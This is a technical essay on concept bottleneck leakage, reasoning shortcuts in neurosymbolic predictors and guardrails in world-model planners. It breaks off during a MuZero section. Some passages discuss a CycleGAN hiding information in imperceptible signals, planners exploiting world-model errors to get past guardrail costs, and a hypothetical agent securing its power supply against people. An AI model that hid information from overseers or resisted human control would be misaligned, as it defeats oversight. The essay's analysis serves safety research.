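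*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data designed so that the concepts were uninformative about the label. Models with soft concepts still classified accurately, while models with hard concepts performed near chance. To keep uncertainty about the concepts without this leakage, the paper proposes running the encoder several times with random parts switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the predictions. This improved accuracy on data where that uncertainty was useful and left it near chance where the concepts were uninformative.

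The most recent test, in Park's (2026) November preprint *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, goes further and removes the meaning of every concept label by shuffling the labels across images before training. Each image kept its correct class but received another image's concepts. A model whose predictions depend on what its concepts mean should then do no better than guessing, which gives 1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

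| Model | Accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Latent class | 1.0% |
| Hard | 1.0% |
| Stochastic | 5.0% |
| Label-free | 65.3% |

The label-free model did about as well as it had with the correct labels. Such models need no human annotation. They take their concept values from CLIP, a network that scores how well a phrase matches an image, and then fit a linear head to the continuous scores. No gradient from the task shaped the concept layer, so the head must have found class information already present in the scores. Correcting concepts also harmed this model. With the correct labels, revealing the true values of 50 concepts lowered its accuracy from 64.8% to 61.2% but raised the latent class model's from 65.5% to 67.5%.

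Park's own design links the concepts to one another. This might have opened a new route for leakage, but the head still receives only binary concepts, and the shuffled test showed no leakage. The links come from latent classes, each a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. When a person confirms black wings, the classes that include them gain weight, which raises the estimated probability of a black body. On the bird photographs, five corrections raised accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for the hard model.

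Unlike Parisini and colleagues' hard models, Park's hard and latent class models train jointly. Their 892 binary concepts also have far more capacity than they need to encode the class, since seven bits are enough to distinguish 100 classes. So the architecture does not explain why Park's models stayed at chance. The concept loss probably does, by training each bit to match its assigned label, and Park's result may not hold when training gives this loss much less weight.

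### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage makes these models impractical. Nobody can list in advance every concept a real task will need. If the list is incomplete, the image contains information about the label that the concepts lack (I(Y; X | C) > 0), and a strict bottleneck has to discard that information.

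Restricting a model to named concepts can greatly reduce its accuracy. When Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which had 500 unlabelled signals alongside the 22 named concepts, identified 73.3% and estimated the concepts about as well as the independent model did.

The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra signals R must supply what the concepts lack, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Each concept's own contribution must also stay in the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss for the model's mistakes after every concept has been set to its true value:

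L_int = L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)

Several leaky models did not improve, or got worse, when a person corrected them on the incomplete bird task. When trained with a strong weight on L_int, they improved with corrections. The hybrid model trained with L_int also used the named concepts much as the independent model did. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted signals for each species. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

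This refutes the claim that leakage always spoils interventions, but it is weaker evidence that a person can understand the model. The hybrid model's advantage of 26 percentage points comes from unnamed signals, and agreement on the five largest weights does not measure the combined contribution of the other 517. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model cannot fully explain its predictions on an incomplete task either, and is less accurate. That is fair, but an observer of the strict model knows that only the listed concepts influenced the answer.

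Leakage can also make a model respond well to corrections. Parisini and colleagues studied concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and use corrections to select between them. Developers often insert random corrections during training, for much the same purpose as L_int. On two of five datasets, the vector that an accurate correction would select came to carry more information about the label than the other. The encoder receives the image, so it can add information about the label to that vector. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat a poor response to corrections as proof of leakage, but don't think a good response rules it out.

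### When conditions change

The safety objection is that extra signals that help on familiar inputs may do harm on unfamiliar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this concern legitimate and does not try to rebut it. The best evidence for it comes from an earlier paper with the same first author. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added specks of black and white noise to test images and then corrected the concepts. They had in mind cases like a grainy X-ray that a radiologist can still read.

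Plain concept bottlenecks were as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones once every concept had been corrected. Each correction replaces an estimate with a constant, so after the last one the noise no longer affects the prediction. Concept embedding models remained far less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. Their corrections choose between vectors computed from the image, and the noise had shifted those vectors away from any the head was trained on. The paper calls this leakage poisoning.

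Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model, MixCEM, that turns the leak down when the model is unsure. It represents concept i as

c̄_i + (1 − H(p̂_i)) · r_i(x)

where c̄_i is a fixed vector for "present" or "absent", r_i(x) is the extra information from the image, and H(p̂_i) is the uncertainty of the concept estimate on a scale from 0 to 1. On noisy inputs, estimates become less certain and the extra information fades. Corrections then helped much more than in other leaky models, and MixCEM stayed close to the best of them on clean images.

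Even with the gate, corrections on noisy images in incomplete tasks did not always restore the accuracy that the model reached on clean ones, and a person cannot correct a concept that the noise has made unreadable. Noise in 5% of pixels cut MixCEM's accuracy on the incomplete bird task from 74.5% to 29.7% before any corrections. The gate also depends on the model's learned uncertainty, so it fails to block leaked information if a strange image produces confident estimates. A plain bottleneck's recovery under full correction does not depend on an uncertainty estimate, because the constants replace everything the head receives.

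Leakage can therefore be an acceptable tradeoff when the concept list is short and the inputs resemble the training data, but it is a poor one when people rely on corrections to recover from unusual inputs. Leakage also differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which a symbol has the wrong meaning altogether but still yields correct answers in training.

### A photograph hidden in a map

Researchers had seen jointly trained networks pass hidden information through a readable layer before the work on concepts began. CycleGAN is a pair of networks that translate between two kinds of image without matched examples. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Network F turns a photograph x into a map, and network G turns a map y into a photograph. Two further networks penalise outputs that look unrealistic,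 and a cyclic consistency loss penalises failure to recover the original after a round trip:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The designers hoped that this loss would make F record the photograph's content in the visible features of the map. But a map leaves out most of a photograph's detail. Many photographs, with different roof colours and trees, correspond to the same map, so its visible features are not enough to reconstruct the original photograph perfectly.

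The reconstructions were nearly perfect anyway. In one example, the generated map showed plain grey where a white roof had a pattern of black dots, yet G restored every dot. Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast and found a faint, fine-grained signal in areas that looked empty. Invisible random noise, about 3 levels out of 256, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which varies slowly across the image, had little effect, so most of the information was in the fine detail and not in the visible map.

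Both networks had adapted to this code. Chu and colleagues could add a faint, computed pattern to almost any map and make G produce a photograph of their choice. The pattern needed became weaker during training, which indicates that G was becoming more sensitive to such signals while F learned to produce them. They warned that losses on chains of networks need care, because one component can exploit another's sensitivity to tiny changes.

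The leak has the same cause as in a concept model with an incomplete list of concepts. Reducing the loss required information that the readable layer had no proper place for, and joint training encoded it where people do not look. Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth channel to the map's three colour channels to hold the missing detail openly, much as the hybrid concept model has separate unlabelled signals. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) instead put a fixed filter between the two networks to remove fine detail, and the generated images became better training data for software that outlines cell nuclei in microscope images.

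## Symbolic reasoning layers and the meaning of their symbols

A neurosymbolic predictor replaces the learned head of a concept model with fixed logic. A neural network, called the extractor, turns an input such as a dashcam picture into symbols such as "pedestrian" and "red light". A logical layer then derives the answer from those symbols and human-written rules. Connecting symbols to the things they should stand for is called symbol grounding.

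### How the logical layer reaches an answer

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), explain the design with a simplified driving task based on BDD-OIA, a collection of annotated dashcam images. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise it may go. In a common version of the design, the extractor gives each symbol a probability, and the layer adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of symbols that fit an answer:

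P(y | x) = (1/Z) Σ_c 1[c and y obey the rules] · p(c | x)

Here x is the picture, c is a combination of symbols and y is an answer. The bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Suppose the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent. Three of the four combinations require the car to stop, and their probabilities add up to 0.18 + 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.92.

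Developers usually train such a system on the final answers alone, because labelling every concept in every picture is expensive. The gradient reaches the extractor through the formula. If r and p are the probabilities of "red light" and "pedestrian", the probability of stopping is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p). At r = 0.9 and p = 0.2, its slope is 1 − p = 0.8 with respect to r and 1 − r = 0.1 with respect to p.

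Now suppose the picture actually shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. The right answer is still "stop", so training raises both probabilities. The probability of "red light" was already higher, and training raises it much more, with nothing in the loss to correct the mistake.

### What the rules do secure

The symbolic layer in a neurosymbolic system can guarantee by construction that the answer obeys the rules, given the symbols. For any combination of symbols the extractor selects, the layer gives zero probability to every answer that contradicts the rules. This holds for any setting of the extractor's parameters and on inputs unlike the training data. It also holds after further training of the extractor, because training never changes the rules. An ordinary network that has learned to follow the same rules has no such guarantee.

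How useful the guarantee is depends on whether a rule involves only the system's answers or also the symbols it extracts. The fuller set of rules for BDD-OIA forbids the car from both stopping and moving forward. This rule involves only the answers, so the system can't choose both even if it misreads a symbol. The pedestrian rule is weaker in practice because it guarantees that the car stops whenever the extractor outputs "pedestrian", but not that the extractor outputs "pedestrian" when someone is on the road.

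Some neurosymbolic methods don't provide even the conditional guarantee. The semantic loss, a well-known alternative, uses the rules only to compute a penalty during training. The system doesn't apply the rules when it runs, so its answer to a new input can break them.

### When "red light" means a pedestrian

The driving task allows a reasoning shortcut, in which symbols with the wrong meanings still give the right answers. If an extractor output "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and never output "pedestrian", the car would still stop whenever it should.

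Suppose the same extractor is then used in an ambulance, with a new rule that in emergencies the vehicle may pass a red light but must still stop for pedestrians.

| What the picture shows | Shortcut's symbols | Ordinary rule: correct / shortcut | Emergency rule: correct / shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | go / go | go / go |
| Red light | "red light" | stop / stop | go / go |
| Pedestrian | "red light" | stop / stop | stop / **go** |
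| Both | "red light" | stop / stop | stop / **go** |

The ambulance drives at pedestrians while following all its rules. No test under the ordinary rule could have revealed the problem, because the two middle columns of symbols and answers fit every possible picture. More data of the same kind would not have helped.

Marconato and colleagues describe other ways the mistake can spread. If the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation will cite a red light. If developers later fine-tune the extractor on a task with stop signs, it may learn to treat those as red lights too. The mistake also weakens formal verification, because a proof that the car always stops for whatever activates "pedestrian" is about people only if that symbol represents people. Shortcuts do no harm, however, to someone who needs only accurate answers that obey the current rules.

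### Counting the wrong meanings

Even a tiny task can have an enormous number of shortcuts. Suppose a system sees two handwritten digits and must say whether their sum is odd or even. One extractor reads the images one at a time and always gives the same symbol for the same digit. The logical layer adds the two symbols and checks whether the result is odd or even. Training includes every pair of digits.

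Let h(a) be the symbol that the extractor gives for the digit a. The answers are all correct if h(a) + h(b) has the same parity as a + b for every pair. That means h(a) − a and h(b) − b are either both even or both odd. Since this must be true of every pair, the extractor either preserves the parity of all ten digits or reverses the parity of all ten. In each case, every digit has five acceptable symbols, which gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 mappings. Together there are

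2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250

mappings with perfect answers, and only one of them reads every digit correctly. Another reads every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1.

Training the system to output the sum itself removes all the shortcuts. When both images show the digit a, the layer must output 2a, so 2h(a) = 2a and h(a) = a. This changes only the rule and the training answers, and keeps the same extractor, images and wiring.

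Marconato and colleagues give a general formula. Write g for the true combination of concepts in an input, β* for the rules, which turn a combination into an answer, and α for a mapping from true combinations to the ones the extractor outputs. The number of shortcuts is

N = Σ_α 1[β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

The sum runs over every mapping the extractor could learn, and the final −1 removes the intended one. The formula assumes that the input always reveals the true concepts and that the concepts always determine the answer. It counts only deterministic shortcuts, in which each combination of true concepts always produces the same symbols.

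If the extractor can learn any mapping and every combination appears in training, M combinations that share an answer can each map to any of the M. They therefore contribute a factor of M^M to the number of mappings that give the correct answers. In the driving task, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", which allows 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts.

The number of shortcuts depends on four things, each of which appears in the formula. One is the set of rules, which determines which combinations of concepts give the same answer. For example, with two yes-or-no concepts and the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂, every combination gives a different answer, so no shortcut exists.

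The combinations of concepts in the training data matter too. If a system learns addition from only 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5, it can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 in the inputs and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, whereas adding more copies of the first two examples would not rule out the wrong one.

A different loss can also exclude some mappings. If the parity system must reconstruct each digit from its symbol, it can no longer give two digits the same symbol. This reduces the 19,531,250 mappings to 2 × 5! × 5! = 28,800, only one of which is correct.

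Finally, the architecture limits which mappings the extractor can learn. Suppose two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the answer is "yes" if they differ. An extractor that processes both images together has 15 shortcuts, while one that processes each image separately has only one, which is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. This separation inside the extractor constrains what the system can learn, but it doesn't settle what the symbols mean.

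The number of shortcuts does not measure how likely training is to find any particular one. A model trained on a task with millions of shortcuts could still learn the intended meanings if something in training favoured them, so finding out what it learns requires experiments.

### When the system also learns the rules

People can't always write down the rules, and some systems learn them along with the symbols. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to these systems. Its results also cover concept bottleneck models trained without concept labels.

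Without labels or given rules, a symbol has no name, so it would be unreasonable to demand that the system call a 4 "4". Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any solution that a person could translate back. A system has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

where α and β are now the learned mapping and the learned rules. P changes the order of the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept one for one. The learned rules must undo both changes before applying the true rules. This is much stricter than allowing any reversible recoding of the signal between two modules, because each learned symbol must still correspond to a single true concept.

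A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of α and β that fits the training data perfectly but does not have this form. The symbols, the rules, or both may be wrong. For example, suppose the training data for the parity task contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. The system can get every training answer right by mapping even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, then subtracting the second symbol from the first. For a 2 followed by a 7, however, it computes 0 − 1 = −1, which is not a possible answer.

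Learned rules increase the number of shortcuts, but by much less than the raw counts suggest. For a parity task with eight digits, Bortolotti and colleagues estimated about 262,000 shortcuts with fixed rules and 5 × 10²⁰ with learned rules. Both counts include shortcuts that swap the two digit positions. Most of the shortcuts with learned rules differ only in their rules for symbols that the extractor never outputs. Without those duplicates, about 4.2 million remain, or 16 times the number with fixed rules.

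The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which training must succeed. It keeps the assumptions that inputs reveal the concepts and that concepts determine the answer, and adds an assumption called extremality about the layer that applies the rules. When two combinations of symbols lead to different answers, extremality requires that a mixture of the two never makes the layer as confident in an answer as the better of the two would alone. A system therefore gains nothing by hedging between symbols. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every system that satisfies extremality and fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics. Researchers call this identifiability, meaning that the data allow only one solution, apart from harmless renaming.

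The theorem reduces a question about all possible trained networks to a finite count. It requires that count to be zero, a condition few realistic tasks are likely to meet.

### What training found

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds of model on answers alone. The table compares DeepProbLog, which has fixed rules, with a concept bottleneck model that learned its rules and received no concept labels. The shapes task sorts computer-generated scenes into three classes. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it detects. A perfect score is 1. Before scoring the symbols, the researchers matched them to the true concepts as well as they could.

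| Task | Rules | Answers | Symbols | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Fixed | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| Sum of two digits | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | Fixed | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Parity of the sum | Learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Shapes | Fixed | 0.99 | 0.25 | – |
| Shapes | Learned | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | Fixed | 0.69 | 0.44 | – |
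| Driving (BDD-OIA) | Learned | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The first four rows are the most informative, because the two digit tasks use the same images and differ only in the answer. Both models learned the digits almost perfectly without digit labels when trained on the sum, which allows no shortcut, but learned the wrong symbols when trained on the parity. Correct rules raised the symbol score, but it remained far from perfect.

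Training also favoured simple shortcuts. Two other models with learned rules answered the parity question well but left about 80% of the digit symbols unused. A model would leave that share unused if it used only two of the ten symbols, which is all that parity needs.

The driving results are weaker evidence because a shortcut by definition gives correct answers, and neither model answered the driving questions well. The models' poor symbols may come from shortcuts or from ordinary failure to learn a hard task.

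In a further experiment, the researchers trained the bottleneck model without any pairs in which an even digit was followed by an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. They varied whether they gave the model concept labels and whether they trained it directly on the correct rules.

| Extra training | Answers on familiar pairs | Answers on withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rules only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
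| Concept labels only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even with both, the learned rules scored only 0.69 on the withheld combinations when the researchers supplied the true concepts, and scores varied widely between runs. Concept labels alone cannot make the rules correct, because rules that are wrong for the withheld combinations never cause an error in training.

Bortolotti and colleagues also tested three remedies that need no concept labels. One rewarded the model for using all its symbols equally, and another made it reconstruct the input. The third, contrastive learning, trained it to give the same symbols to altered copies of an image and different symbols to different images. When added to concept supervision on the parity task, none of these improved the symbols or the rules, either alone or all together. Contrastive learning did stop the model from merging digits, but a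 model that distinguishes the digits can still assign them the wrong meanings.

### Checking the rules before training

Since the count depends on the rules and not on the trained network, developers can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a puzzle in which each of the network's outputs must stand for one concept and the rules limit the possible assignments. The system has no shortcuts if the puzzle has exactly one solution.

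Suppose four outputs, n₀ to n₃, stand for the digits 0 to 3 in some order, and the rules require that n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2, 3), but (0, 2, 1, 3) and six others also work. No rule connects the two pairs of outputs, so swapping the digits within either pair, or exchanging one pair's digits with the other's, still satisfies both rules.

A natural test for shortcuts is to swap two concepts in a valid solution and see whether this breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues proved that when outputs and concepts correspond one to one, a system without shortcuts always passes, meaning that every swap breaks a rule. But a system can also pass and still have shortcuts. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous output, counting from 2 back round to 0. Swapping any two values breaks this rule, but shifting all three does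 not, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy it as well as (0, 1, 2) does.

A complete check has to search for a second solution. In general this problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver that took little more than half a second on each of eight benchmarks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 solutions. When each concept had to belong to exactly one output, two benchmarks had no shortcuts. Both driving benchmarks reached the 10,000 limit.

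The same analysis bounds the number of concept labels a developer needs. If there are k shortcuts and r possible concepts, identifying the intended solution takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, and at most the number of outputs on which the solutions disagree. In the four-digit example, k = 7 and r = 4, so the minimum is two, and two are enough. Labeling n₀ as 0 forces n₃ to be 3 and leaves two solutions, and labeling n₁ as 1 then identifies the intended one.

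BDD-OIA is a less favourable case. The researchers' repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 outputs by hand, so the rules determined none of the symbols' meanings. The researchers built the driving puzzles from a few artificial examples, and a full training set might rule out more solutions. Their method also requires explicit rules, so it does not apply to networks that learn their own rules.

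### What the remedies cost

Marconato and colleagues review ten remedies and find none that is reliable and also needs few resources. Each of the main options changes one of the four factors in the count.

| Remedy | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Annotators, and in the worst case labels for every combination of concepts | The extractor fits the labelled combinations and misreads others |
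| A few typical examples of each concept | A small number of labels | Examples of a concept do not form a distinct group |
| Several tasks with shared concepts | Answers for every task | One shortcut works for all the tasks |
| Richer rules | An expert who can find and resolve the ambiguity | The task allows no further rules |
| Separate processing of each object | A way to isolate the objects | The system confuses concepts within one object |
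| Reconstruction of the input | An additional network | A one-for-one exchange of symbols survives |

Richer rules can take very little work to add. In the driving task, a developer could add the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. An extractor that reads pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule on any picture of a pedestrian next to a green light. This works only if the data include such pictures and someone has noticed the ambiguity. Addition can't be repaired this way, because any extra rule would make it a different operation.

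Training on several tasks helps only if their shortcuts differ. The system in the earlier example learned from 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. If it also learned from the products, 20 and 6, it could still swap 4 and 5, because the swap changes neither their sum nor their product. Marconato and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to state that including the products leaves only the intended reading. A third task, which asks whether the first or second digit in each pair is larger, would rule out the swap.

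Concept labels and typical examples removed all shortcuts in the arithmetic and logic benchmarks that the review covers, but neither did so in the driving benchmark BDD-OIA. Developers with a limited budget can still spend it on teaching the system the distinctions that matter. A driving system may never need to identify the kind of obstacle blocking the road, but it should be able to distinguish a pedestrian from a red light before anyone changes its rules.

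Large pretrained models may reduce the cost of concept supervision. Marconato and colleagues expect training on huge numbers of captioned images to work partly like such supervision, since a model must distinguish colours and shapes to match pictures with captions. But they also cite evidence that these models misidentify some basic concepts. Language models that write both the symbols and the program for solving a task sometimes produce badly grounded symbols that still give accurate results.

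When developers cannot remove a shortcut, they can try to make it easier to detect. Ordinary neurosymbolic predictors tend to be very confident even in symbols with the wrong meaning, partly because many extractors treat symbols as independent. In the earlier task of deciding whether two binary digits differ, such an extractor can express uncertainty between (1, 0) and (0, 1) only by giving each digit a one-half probability of being 1. But this also gives (1, 1) a probability of one quarter, which implies the wrong answer, so training discourages the extractor from expressing that uncertainty.

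The BEARS method avoids this by training several extractors, typically five to ten, and rewarding them for learning different solutions. One may read pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse, but all of them must agree on green lights if the task determines what "green light" means. Averaging their outputs therefore gives low confidence only to the symbols the task leaves ambiguous. The method does not correct those symbols, but a developer can ask annotators to label the most uncertain ones first, which takes fewer labels than choosing them by an ordinary predictor's confidence.

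## Learned planners and world models

Some agents apply fixed costs to futures that a network has learned to predict, much as a neurosymbolic predictor applies fixed rules to symbols that a network has learned to extract. The agent's network is called a world model, and it predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. A cost module scores the predicted states, and a planner searches for the actions with the lowest cost.

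### Guardrails on predicted states

The best-known advocate of this design is the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, executive chairman of the company AMI Labs. Let z₀ be the agent's representation of the present, a_t its action at step t, and W the world model, so that ẑ₁ = W(z₀, a₀), ẑ₂ = W(ẑ₁, a₁), and so on. The planner looks for the actions that minimize

C_task(ẑ_T) + Σ_t C_guard(ẑ_t)

C_task is zero if the last predicted state accomplishes the task, and grows the further that state is from accomplishing it. C_guard, the guardrail, is high for any predicted state in which, for example, someone gets hurt. The search changes only the actions and none of the learned parameters.

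In *World Models* (2026), a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun argues that developers can make an objective-driven agent "intrinsically safe" because it must respect its guardrails in everything it does. He says that developers make language models safe by fine-tuning them, and that someone can always find a prompt that breaks the conditioning. In his view, no one can jailbreak an objective-driven agent this way because it can only optimize its objectives.

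If fixed code computes the guardrail cost and the planner chooses every action, the architecture guarantees that no prompt or setting of the world model's parameters can remove the guardrail cost from the total cost. But the planner can still accept a higher guardrail cost in exchange for a lower task cost. Suppose a robot's fast route has a task cost of 1 and a guardrail cost of 3, while its slow route has a task cost of 6 and a guardrail cost of 0. The planner picks the fast route because its total is 4 rather than 6. A designer can prevent this by discarding every plan whose guardrail cost exceeds a limit, and LeCun's slides for an earlier lecture describe guardrails as constraints.

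Even a strict limit applies only to predicted states. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner selects it, and the robot may have no time to stop. The guardrail has worked as designed, as the pedestrian rule does when the extractor misses a pedestrian.

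LeCun's 2022 paper on the architecture proposed a guardrail in the form of a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that training cannot change. Designers would have to write its terms, which cover pain, hunger and curiosity, as well as finding human pain unpleasant. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that nobody knows what code would produce the social terms, such as the one for human pain. An agent that minimizes hunger also has a reason to secure its own power supply against people who might not recharge it.

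Byrnes considers filling the gap with a network trained to predict how people rate video frames for signs of human joy, praise and pain. Developers then freeze the network inside the cost module. The agent searches for whatever the network rates highly, which could include drugged people who keep thanking it, or a film whose odd textures happen to raise its score. Freezing the network stops it from drifting but doesn't make its ratings accurate in situations unlike its training examples. LeCun's design also has a trainable critic that estimates future costs, and Byrnes expects the search to find the critic's errors too.

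This objection is strongest for a general agent with a wide choice of actions. A limit on the force in a robot's arm, by contrast, is easy to write and measure. But errors in the world model affect simple cost functions too.

### When the planner finds the model's mistakes

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested how often planning goes wrong in this way. LeCun presents two of the three world models they used, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel (LeWM), as examples of his approach. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, fits a distribution to those 30, and samples the next 300 from it. It repeats this for 30 rounds.

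Searching longer can produce worse plans. On a task called Wall, where the agent must pass through a door between two rooms, the share of plans that worked in the simulator peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then dropped to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Some candidates get a low predicted cost only because the model underestimates their true cost, and a longer search finds more of them. Tian and colleagues call the resulting plans adversarial, after the images that people optimize to fool a classifier.

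Researchers counted the problems that a planner had solved in an earlier round but could no longer solve by the final one. MPPI is another common search method.

| World model | Task | Planner | Solved in some round | Lost by the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 |
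| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 |

Seven of the 13 combinations they tried lost between 14% and 68% of the solved problems, and the other six lost at most 8%.

The model's own predictions did not reveal the failures. On Wall, the predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones about as well as chance (0.51, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nearly all the failing plans ended in predicted states that looked as ordinary as real frames. Limiting actions to the range in the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52% to 37% but left them at 16% on Cube, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

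These experiments had a goal and no guardrail, so they are indirect evidence about safety. But a guardrail that scored the same predicted states would have received the same wrong information. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* helps to explain the problem for LeCun's family of models, which predict abstract representations instead of pixels. This 2026 paper bounds the regret, the amount by which the chosen plan falls short of the best one:

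regret ≤ 2Tc · √(max_a R(a))

T is the number of steps, c is a constant, and R(a) is the world model's error for action a. The bound depends on the action with the largest error. Training usually lowers the average error on recorded actions, but a planner can choose actions that were not recorded.

Developers can reduce the problem. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer actions from pairs of successive states, then penalized plans whose actions differed from those the network inferred from the predicted states. The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five lead to the same place, so the check compares only the sum of each five actions. The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. Much of the trouble on Wall came from training data whose recorded positions did not match the images, and a model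 fine-tuned on corrected positions reached 82%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead trains the world model on states and actions altered slightly to make its predictions as wrong as possible.

Both remedies lower the error rate without bounding it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guarding directly by giving world-model predictions a progressively larger role in controlling language-model agents, and safety did not steadily improve. Using the predictions to constrain actions sometimes made the agents safer, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the constraints could reduce the number of tasks completed.

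### What joint training does to the world model

World models of LeCun's type have two learned parts. An encoder E turns an observation into a representation, and a predictor P estimates the representation of the next observation. If x comes before action a and y after it, the basic loss is

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

If E and P are trained together on this loss alone, E can learn to give the same output for every observation. P can then predict that output perfectly, and the loss is zero. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss this failure, called collapse, in *Learning Abstractions*. DINO-WM avoids it by using a frozen encoder from another project. LeWorldModel trains its encoder with an extra loss term that spreads the representations out evenly in all directions.

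A representation that has not collapsed may still lack information that a guardrail needs. LeCun sees it as an advantage that these models can drop unpredictable details. Dropping them often helps planning, but a cost function computed from the representation cannot penalize a hazard that the encoder has left out.

The guardrail can itself distort the model if developers use it as a training signal. LeCun is quoted in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* as explaining that the gradient of the cost can pass back through the other modules "for planning, reasoning, or learning". Those uses have different effects. Write φ for the parameters of W:

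∂C/∂a = ∂C/∂ẑ · ∂ẑ/∂a

∂C/∂φ = ∂C/∂ẑ · ∂ẑ/∂φ

The first line changes the action until the model predicts less harm. The second changes the model until it predicts less harm from the same action. Freezing the guardrail does not prevent this, since the rest of a system can still adapt to a frozen part. To keep the model's predictions independent of the agent's intended goal, developers have to block the second gradient and train W only on its prediction errors.

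### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, does the opposite. It trains its model entirely on quantities that matter for choosing moves. It reached top performance in chess, Go and Atari video games without being given a simulator for its search. One network turns the observation into an internal state, a second predicts the next internal state after each action, and a third estimates the value of a state and the best policy there. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) writes the loss for a model that predicts K steps ahead as

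l = Σ_k [ CE(π̂_k, π_k) + CE(v̂_k, v_k) + CE(r̂_k, r_k) ]

CE is cross-entropy. The three terms compare the predicted policy, value and reward with their targets. The policy and value targets come from MuZero's own search and from later results in the game. No term compares the predicted internal state with the real next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transition model therefore has no explicit target of its own.

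Grimm and colleagues gave this kind of model a precise description in 2020. For a policy π and a value function v, define the one-step estimate

(T_π v)(s) = E[ r + γ v(s′) ]

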